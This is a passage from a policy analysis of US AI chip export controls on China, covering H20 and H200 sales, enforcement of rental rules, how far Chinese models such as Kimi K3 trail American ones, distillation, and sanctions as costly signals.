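Huawei looks far stronger inside China. Nvidia had 55 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, an analyst at Hutong Research told The Straits Times. In August 2026 the market research firm TrendForce (2026) expected Chinese designers, of which Huawei is by far the largest, to take nearly 90 percent of the high-end market that year. But market share is a poor measure of supply, and Chinese firms gained much of theirs because Nvidia's chips disappeared from the legal market. SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more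 than a year for the latest chips.

### Selling China weaker chips

Washington could have let American companies meet much of this unmet demand, and twice under Donald Trump it decided to let them meet some of it. The first decision concerned Nvidia's H20 chip. The administration restricted the chip in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion loss, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025), a think tank with some corporate funding. By August the administration had agreed to allow sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Phenomenal World 2025).

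Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the H20. McGuire thought this was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. In December 2025 Trump did offer a better one, the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. BIS set the terms in January 2026:

- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- For each product, the seller may ship China no more than half of what it ships to customers in the United States.
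- The seller must certify that the sales will not delay American orders.
- Buyers must screen their own customers and keep the chips away from military and intelligence users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

Because of this testing, the chips pass through the United States on their way to China, where the US government collects its share as a 25 percent duty when they enter the United States. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centers abroad, so Chinese companies would have to use these chips in China.

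The cap on sales was still high. CNAS (2026) calculated that it allowed almost 900,000 H200s, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce that year. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gave nearly the same number. Epoch AI later gave a higher estimate of production, with Huawei's 2026 output roughly equal to 900,000 H200s.

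McGuire's main complaint in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* is that BIS could not enforce its own conditions. High-bandwidth memory is scarce worldwide, so nearly any chip made for China uses memory that could have gone into a chip for an American buyer, and a seller can hardly certify that it doesn't. The most likely buyers included Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. McGuire also worried about the precedent. If BIS applied the same 50 percent formula to Nvidia's GB300 in 2027, it could allow China to buy 2.5 million of them, and China would add more than ten times as much computing power that year as it could with Chinese chips alone.

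### How many H200s arrived

In December 2025, Nvidia planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s to China by mid-February, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025). Chinese officials were considering whether to require buyers to also purchase a set ratio of domestic chips. In January, Chinese customs officers were told to block the H200s, and in April Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China (Jordamøn, *Two Can Play at That Game*, 2026).

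Beijing later relented a little. By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA and based on unnamed sources. About 600,000 more were being held in Hong Kong until China approved their import. Officials had reportedly told companies that they could use limited numbers for training but should run their finished models on Chinese chips.

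Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. At about $25,000 a chip, the price CSIS used for H100s, that would be fewer than 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

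If the estimate is right, the chips in Hong Kong have computing power equal to about 13 percent of China's total, and Beijing's decision is keeping them out of the mainland. Prices inside China suggest that companies want them badly. By the end of October, sellers were offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, three times the price a year earlier.

CNA also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the export rules. A chip below the 4,800 TPP threshold has at most 30% of an H100's computing power, so 3 million could provide up to 900,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as Huawei's 2026 output. Connecting so many weak chips for a large training run would be difficult, but they could run trained models. It is unclear whether Beijing will allow the imports.

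### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Supporters of selling chips to China argue that the purchases keep it dependent on American technology, while bans create customers for Huawei. ITIF (2025) welcomed the H200 decision, saying the ban "had been achieving exactly what China wanted" by pushing Chinese companies toward domestic chips. It added that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip. Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

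In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (June 2026), ITIF president Daniel Castro notes that Chinese developers once built almost everything on Nvidia's chips and CUDA software but now increasingly design for Chinese hardware. He argues that no company can build a billion-dollar business on chips that the next administration might cut off. Castro accepts that the controls have delayed projects and raised costs, but expects them to create a stronger competitor in the long run.

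IFP replies that Chinese companies want far more chips than Huawei can make, so American chips would add to China's total without taking many orders from Huawei. It adds that Beijing would protect Huawei anyway by requiring public bodies to buy its chips. Events in 2026 support the second point. When offered the H200, Beijing blocked most of the shipments, and its regulators have told state-funded data-center projects to use only domestic chips, according to Reuters reporting that Heffernan cites. Castro could answer that Beijing acted this way because earlier bans had taught it not to rely on American suppliers. Both may be true, in which case the controls helped create a policy that lifting them no longer reverses.

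Restrictions on Nvidia's chips increase demand for Huawei's, while restrictions on HBM and chipmaking machines limit how many chips Huawei can make, though the argument often treats the two as one. Because SMIC is nearly at capacity and HBM is scarce, more demand will do little to raise output in the next few years. After the November rule, Tencent considered moving up to half of its planned 2027 Nvidia spending, at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion), to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance also planned to shift spending to domestic chips. But Chinese suppliers cannot expand fast enough, and Tencent's total spending is likely to fall in 2027 (Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), relaying Reuters).

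Castro's case is stronger for software and for the longer term. Huawei's programming tools are years behind CUDA, but Epoch AI thinks they could improve quickly if China's best developers had to use them, because they would find and help fix the faults. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run one of its models on the Ascend 950. Huawei also expects its AI chip revenue to reach $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, which would give it more to invest in the next generation. To slow this progress, the US could sell China older Nvidia chips while still withholding HBM and chipmaking machines, although Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that it might find few buyers.

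### What stricter enforcement could change by 2030

The size of the gap in the next few years depends heavily on the Remote Access Rule. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power, but a third of what it has in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. It also estimates how much the rule would delay China in reaching a given amount of this large-cluster computing power. Each 10 percent of rented capacity that the rule stops adds a little more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so BIS would have to stop roughly half of that capacity to cause a six-month delay.

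BIS has already limited growth in another way. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to ship 1.12 million H200s to their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the agency returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the capacity that Chinese companies use abroad.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) compares two policies through 2030. Under a transactional policy, Washington would let Chinese companies keep renting American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it would restrict chip rental, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, in any country.

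Under the transactional policy, the American lead peaks at 7:1 in 2027. Under strict enforcement, it doubles that year, from 6:1 to 12:1. The ratio can change this fast because most AI chips are new. Nvidia alone will ship more computing power in 2026 than all chip designers combined had sold by the end of 2025, so China falls far behind in any year when it adds little.

By 2030 the result also depends on how fast China expands its own chip production:

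| Ratio of US to Chinese computing power in 2030 | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

On Rhodium's rounded figures, and assuming the same American total throughout, growth in Chinese production matters about as much as the choice between strict enforcement and the transactional policy. China has about 6 percent as much computing power as the United States when the American lead is 17 to 1, 20 percent at 5 to 1 and 33 percent at 3 to 1. Fast production growth therefore adds 13 or 14 percentage points under either policy, and choosing the transactional policy over strict enforcement adds about the same. Rhodium calls Chinese production the dominant variable under strict enforcement, and the fall from 17 to 5 seems to support this, but ratios exaggerate the difference.

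However, US policy may affect how quickly Chinese production grows. If strict enforcement made it grow quickly and selling to China kept it slow, the United States would have a 5-to-1 lead in 2030 under either policy. Strict enforcement would then have given the United States a larger lead for only a few years and left it with a more self-sufficient rival. If production grows at the same pace under either policy, strict enforcement leaves China with far less computing power in 2030 than selling would.

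Epoch AI's work on HBM supports the second possibility, at least until 2028, because factories and yields limit Huawei's output more than a lack of customers does. The outlook after that is less certain, since China expects to have much more memory capacity by then and Huawei should be starting to use LogicFolding in its AI chips. Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely commit to neither policy, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.

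## Whether the controls have held back Chinese AI models

Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, but their best models trail by only months. Critics of the controls see this as proof that the policy has failed. Supporters answer that Chinese models would be even better without the controls, and that the chip shortage has led Chinese companies to pause subscriptions, release models late and rely on American models for training data.

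### DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. According to The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, DeepSeek did this by making better use of the limited connections between its H800 chips. R1 is weaker evidence against the controls than many people thought, because DeepSeek used good chips that the first rule did not cover.

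Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup with roughly 300 employees, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. A week earlier, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories were too short of computing power to reach the frontier (The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). In Arena's blind comparisons of models' answers, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see (Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026)).

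K3 did less well in broader comparisons. Moonshot published its results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so these lists tend to favor their own models. K3 came tenth on the Vals Index, which tests more practical work, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026).

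*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July by government testing institutes in Britain and the United States, tested whether K3 could turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of the 24 percent scored by the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.AI. But K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

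The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest models with private weights succeeded six and seven times.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) also points out that K3's overall cyber rating rests on a single benchmark. Even so, a difference of 0 against 20 is too large for these caveats to account for. K3 was well behind the frontier in hacking, though it was near the frontier in some kinds of coding.

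### How many months behind

Researchers usually express the gap as a length of time. They take a model's score and look up when a leading closed model first reached it. Most of them compare open-weight models with closed ones, but nearly all the best open-weight models have been Chinese, so the results roughly measure China's lag.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. On the day its weights came out, R1 was 130 days behind. K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November. By 3 December K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the 29 days since. Measuring just after a release therefore makes the lag look smaller. If no Chinese developer improved on K3.1 Pro before the end of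 June 2027, the lag would reach about 300 days.

Other estimates range from three to seven months:

| Source | Date | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
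| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

Estimates of the gap vary partly because they test different skills. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's general index since January, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer gaps in hacking and visual reasoning.

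Even among hacking tests, the measured lag depends on the type of test. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British institute AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but only matched a model from nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models had gained ground. It warned, however, that they might not repeat the unusually large jumps that two American models had made in April 2026. Epoch AI's October figure, which uses the newer GLM-5.3, gives some support to that warning.

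Developers can also prepare for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. If the private tests measure the lag more accurately, most of the figures in the table are too low.

Changes to an index can look like changes in the models. On 1 September the best open model trailed the leader of Artificial Analysis's main index by three points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). By late November K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 points, 47 to 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. American companies had released better models in between, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that checks for made-up answers.

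Months are an awkward unit too, because their value depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Mozilla used data from the evaluator METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The best closed models handled tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and that length doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

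If closed models instead doubled their task length every four months, the same ratio would give a lag of only 3.2 months, though open models would be no closer in ability. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that K3 was fewer months behind than its predecessors but that "the months are denser now".

### Service limits and delayed releases

A shortage of chips can hurt a developer without lowering its models' test scores. In July 2025, days after launching Kimi K2, Moonshot publicly acknowledged that the model was very slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a launch to avoid similar slowdowns, according to Mint. Alibaba, which owns a large cloud business, coped better. A year later, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).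 American companies are also short of chips, so some of these problems would probably have occurred without the controls.

K3 was also expensive by the standards of Chinese models. The Decoder cites Artificial Analysis figures of $0.94 per task for K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 cost $0.47, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. K3 is large and tends to generate a lot of text per task. Its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one common way of running it requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Moonshot cannot legally import those chips into China, but an American company can buy them and run K3.

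Moonshot had released a major model every six months, with K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. In late November 2026 Reuters reported that the company expects the interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times). Kimi K4 might then arrive around mid-2027 instead of in January. Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers, and a person familiar with its operations said that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe, where the same threshold of roughly 750 H100s applies.

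Z.AI was already late with GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One of Reuters' sources said the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. The company says GLM-5.4 performs like much larger models.

These reports rely on unnamed people, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a total cutoff that has not happened. The rule cannot explain why Z.AI missed its November date, because it had been in force for only a week and operators with Chinese tenants have until February to obtain licences. Reuters' source blamed the original delay partly on American companies' success in blocking distillation.

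### Distillation, efficiency and rented chips

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, spares a developer much of the trial and error that went into that model. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Reuters reported that Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta as Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models' answers harder to collect.

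Distillation makes it harder to judge the effect of the controls, because it can produce a good model without many chips. If K3 scores well because it was distilled from American models, its success is weaker evidence of what China can do with limited computing power. And if Chinese models now fall behind because American companies have blocked distillation, that would not be evidence that the chip controls work.

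The White House accused Chinese companies of illicit distillation within about a week of K3's launch. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some AI experts doubted the White House's claim that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable 5. The dates partly support their doubts. According to Raschka's timeline, Fable 5 was available by 9 June, five weeks before K3's launch, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide for part of that time because of the Commerce Department's licence order. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to refine a nearly finished model, but five weeks is very little time to train one of that size from scratch. It may also have collected answers from older Claude models. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in the model's design.

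Test scores do not show how much of Kimi K3's performance came from distillation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation, since a model trained on another's outputs may do well on familiar tasks but fall short of the original on others. But Moonshot may have put more effort into coding. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain K3's results, and thezvi judged that it clearly contributed but was nowhere near the full explanation.

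Chinese developers have also learned to get more out of each chip. K3 divides part of its network into 896 specialised sections, called experts, and uses only 16 at a time, so most of its parameters are idle. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*, Moonshot says two further design changes make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning extra computing power and data into ability. The chip shortage probably encouraged such work. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind says Moonshot built its own software system, Mooncake, because it did not have enough GPUs. But Moonshot published a technical report on K3, and American companies can apply the same methods to far more chips.

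Moonshot's use of rented chips weakens the argument that K3 proves the controls ineffective. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says Moonshot's small, talented team made up for much of its lack of computing power, but adds that Chinese companies can easily rent GPUs abroad. Since Moonshot trains mostly on rented capacity and prefers foreign providers, it probably trained K3 at least partly on American chips that the rules did not clearly bar it from renting. K3's success therefore shows that the controls had a large gap, but not how well Moonshot would do if BIS closed it.

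### China without the controls

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Comparing the periods before and after them helps little, because BIS issued the first broad rules in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index falls exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, as thezvi notes, but this does not rule out an effect, because the controls have been in force for most of that trend.

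The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, almost three months more than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. Amazon can buy Nvidia's best chips, so a lag of several months can have causes other than export controls. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon may have chosen to spend less on Ergo than it could have, while Moonshot was using as much computing power as it could get.

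The small lag is also compatible with a large national shortage of chips. James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that pushing the frontier forward takes ever more computing power, while reaching any given level takes less and less over time. If, for illustration, the requirement for a given level fell by a factor of three each year, a developer whose training run was a third as large as an American rival's would match the rival's model about a year later, and a four-month lag would correspond to a run about 1.4 times smaller. One company can keep its training runs fairly close in size to American ones by concentrating its chips on them, even if its country has a fraction of the total. The shortage would then mean fewer experiments, fewer competing developers and slower service.

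### What the experts disagree about

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has long supported strict controls, which benefit his company commercially because it competes with Chinese developers. In May 2026 he said China was still six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). When K3 appeared ten weeks later, some claimed the lead had vanished, but K3 remained far behind in hacking in the joint British and American test.

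Other supporters describe the policy as a way to buy time. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, calls DeepSeek's engineering impressive but describes its approach as a "fast follower" strategy that adapts what others have already achieved. Rasser argues that efficiency cannot replace computing power for the next generation of models, and that the United States should use the years it gains to extend its lead and strengthen its alliances. Sanders says the controls are effective even at current levels of smuggling, because they make AI development much more expensive for China. thezvi objects when some people respond to each Chinese success by arguing that the United States should sell China more chips. Those chips would help Chinese companies run their models and build better ones.

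Critics draw different lessons from K3. Nvidia, led by Jensen Huang, has argued that restrictions send buyers to Chinese suppliers. That argument does not depend on how good Chinese models are, since Huang is concerned with whose chips developers use. When the White House hinted at restrictions on Chinese models in July, Huang published a letter against limits on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said K3 showed that the United States must not slow its own developers with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. His argument is about American rules for American companies, so someone could accept it and still want strict controls on chips.

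Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the gap between Chinese and leading American models would probably widen in the near term, but that moving to domestic chips could make China's industry less vulnerable to the controls over time. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says the effect will vary by company. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips.

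Much of the disagreement is about the time frame and what counts as success. Sanders expects China to build its own AI chip industry eventually and asks whether the United States should equip it to compete today. Critics such as Castro of ITIF accept that the controls have delayed Chinese projects but think the delay isn't worth creating a stronger rival.

### Training models and using them

Some analysts think the controls matter less for training the best models than for using AI on a large scale. A developer trains a model once and can rent or smuggle the chips it needs. Running the model takes more chips with every additional user and task. Mint argued in 2025 that access to chips for inference was the real bottleneck for China's AI industry, since its best-funded laboratories were still launching training runs similar in size to Western ones. Somaia similarly says of K3 that a small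 laboratory can make a frontier model "even if it can't afford to serve one".

If the controls limit running models (inference) more than training them, the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones understates the controls' effect. A Chinese company might have a model nearly as good as an American one but run far fewer copies of it, which would limit how much work AI does in Chinese offices, factories and laboratories. Washington would also have weakened the controls where they had most effect by allowing sales of the H20, a chip suited to inference. However, training and use overlap, because developers improve models partly by having them attempt problems repeatedly, which is itself inference.

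Moonshot and DeepSeek partly get around the shortage of computing power by publishing their models' weights, which lets companies elsewhere run the models on American chips. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, attributes part of China's tolerance for open releases to this shortage, and so regards open models as partly an unintended result of the export controls. Open releases help Chinese models spread abroad but do less for users in China, where the chips are scarce.

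In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen, a research fellow at Harvard, says American policy has slowed China's leading laboratories but may harm American interests in the long run, because wide use of AI matters more than having the best model. Wide use depends on local governments, investors and manufacturers being willing to try robots and AI systems in factories, and chip controls do not directly affect that willingness. But the factories will still need chips to run the models, so a lasting shortage would slow the spread of AI that Chen considers decisive.

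### What 2027 could show

The Remote Access Rule may provide better evidence than the past four years have. Until now, Chinese developers could meet much of their need for American chips by renting them. If BIS enforces the rule, the two sides of the argument predict different things:

| What to watch | If chips are the main limit | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K4 | Arrives around mid-2027 or later | Arrives close to the usual six-month schedule |
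| Developers that depend on rented Nvidia chips | Fall behind Chinese rivals that already use domestic chips | Keep pace with those rivals |
| First strong models from Chinese chips alone | Trail by much more than today's models | Trail by about as much as today's models |

The campaign against distillation complicates the test because it intensified in the same months. Chan suggests separating the two effects by looking at which releases are late. Distillation mainly helps with post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks, so blocking it should delay the smaller updates between major releases. Restricting rented chips should mainly delay flagship models, which need long pretraining runs to build their basic abilities. The evidence from Z.AI is mixed. GLM-5.4 came out while the larger GLM-5.5 was delayed, which fits a lack of chips, but Reuters' source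 blamed the delay partly on the blocking of distillation.

Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Chen says DeepSeek had already trained its V4 model, released in April 2026, without Nvidia chips. If so, V4 is early evidence on that question. On the British institute's short hacking tasks, V4 matched a model from five months earlier. But on the long simulated attack, it did worse than an American model that was already seven months old and had not been the best at hacking even when new. Chan, however, still describes models trained fully on domestic chips as the benchmark "going forward".

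The test also depends on what BIS does after the February deadline for existing rentals. If it lets most of them continue, another strong Chinese model in 2027 would be weak evidence of how Chinese developers fare without American chips.

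## Export controls as a signal to other countries

The controls could change what other countries buy even if they did nothing to slow Chinese developers, and some analysts think this is their most important effect. On this view, foreign governments learn from chip rules whom Washington trusts, what they can gain by siding with it, and what they will lose by keeping ties to China.

*Economic Sanctions*, a late-1980s paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that governments impose sanctions chiefly to send signals, and would keep doing so despite poor results. Defenders of export controls can use this kind of argument to excuse almost any failure. If chips leak into China, they can reply that the message was what counted. Testing the argument requires asking what the message is, who receives it and why anyone would believe it.

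### Lindsay's five purposes

In a 1986 study of trade sanctions, the political scientist James Lindsay distinguished five purposes, which Venteicher (2009) reviews in the dissertation *What Economic Sanctions Signal*. Each can be compared with the chip controls:

| Purpose | What the government wants | Closest example in chip policy |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The target changes its behavior | G42, the Emirati technology company, removes Huawei equipment to get Nvidia chips |
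| Subversion | The target's government weakens or falls | None |
| Deterrence | The target does not repeat what it did | BIS puts suspected smugglers on the Entity List |
| International symbolism | Other countries take note | BIS publishes the 2025 country tiers |
| Domestic symbolism | Voters see their government acting | Politicians announce new limits on China |

The main controls on China fit none of these purposes well. Washington has not named anything Beijing could do to get the best chips back, so it is not asking for compliance. The controls are closer to what Venteicher calls economic warfare, meaning pressure that serves only to weaken an adversary before an armed conflict. Venteicher excludes such cases from the study because they do not really coerce or signal. The comparison is loose, since the United States and China are not at war, but it suggests that the signal lies mostly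 in how Washington treats third countries.

Export controls are harder for other countries to interpret when they serve a symbolic purpose at home. The sociologist Johan Galtung observed in 1967 that governments turn to sanctions when they cannot use force and fear that doing nothing will look like complicity. If BIS tightens a rule mainly to satisfy Congress, Indonesia or Poland learns little about its own standing with the United States.

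### Why a signal has to cost something

Any government can announce that it is serious. Listeners learn something only if an unserious government would have been less likely to make the same announcement. Suppose a foreign ministry thinks it equally likely that Washington will keep a strict policy for years or drop it soon. A committed administration would issue a given rule 90 percent of the time. If issuing it costs nothing, an uncommitted one might do so 80 percent of the time, and the ministry's confidence after seeing the rule barely moves:

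0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53 percent.

If the rule is so costly that an uncommitted administration would issue it only 10 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 90 percent. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show the difference between a costly signal and cheap talk.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty they will face only if they back down. A president who makes a public commitment, for example, may lose support at home by abandoning it. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied in the 1950s how the United States could make its threats to fight believable.

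In Fearon's model of military crises, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war. With chip controls, the comparable danger is that a government keeps a bad rule because dropping it would be embarrassing.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that costs differ in two respects, namely when the sender pays them and whether they depend on what the sender does later. Combining the two gives four kinds:

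| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example from chip policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | The billions of dollars that Nvidia lost when BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | The sales to China that American companies give up each year |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if the sender backs down | A limit written into law, which a president would have to fight Congress to undo |
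| Reducible | Now, but the sender can recover it by following through | G42's removal of Huawei equipment, which pays off if it keeps its promise and the chips keep coming |

In Quek's experiments, sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. In a survey experiment reported in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that both of Fearon's signals affected how members of Israel's parliament judged another side's resolve. Politicians seem to read costly signals roughly as the theory supposes, at least in an experiment.

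### Which chip controls are costly

Refusing to sell China the best chips is the most expensive of these signals. China was once one of Nvidia's largest markets, and American companies have given up much of that business year after year. Nvidia bears the loss directly, so the refusal is evidence of Washington's resolve only to the extent that the loss also hurts politicians, through lower tax revenue and the companies' lobbying against the controls.

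Blocking chip exports also costs Nvidia less in lost sales than it once did. Nvidia cannot make enough chips to satisfy its American customers, so it can usually sell a chip that BIS keeps out of China or Malaysia to someone else. The H20 was an exception, because Nvidia had designed it for China. But when Washington lets the Emirates have chips that American companies want, it leaves fewer for those companies, so other governments have reason to take the approval seriously.

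The AI Diffusion Rule would have cost American companies a lot of money, which is why Nvidia and Oracle fought it. But the Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office, so the Trump administration would have faced the political consequences of enforcing it. Donald Trump had not promised to keep the rule and lost little by dropping it, so by Fearon's test the tiers were close to cheap talk.

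The Remote Access Rule is harder to classify. American chipmakers and server companies lose some sales to data centers with Chinese tenants. But American cloud companies can install chips in the five named countries without a licence, while their local and Japanese competitors need one. According to Venteicher, some economists attribute sanctions to domestic interest groups that want protection from foreign competitors. A Malaysian operator could easily see the American exemption that way. When American companies profit from a rule, other countries cannot tell whether security is the reason for it.

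The Commerce Secretary's power to add countries to the list imposes no burden until the Secretary uses it. It may still work as a threat, because BIS showed it was willing to name countries when it listed the first five.

### Chokepoints

A costly signal still needs some power behind it, and *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains where that power comes from. Global business tends to run through a few hubs, because companies gain by joining the network that others already use. A government with authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") and collect information from whatever passes through it (the "panopticon effect").

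To use a network against other countries, a government needs suitable laws and agencies as well as hubs. Farrell and Newman contrast SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers, with the internet. Acting with its allies, the United States could monitor SWIFT and exclude countries from it. On the internet, it could collect enormous amounts of data through American companies, but it had no institutions for forcing those companies to cut other countries off.

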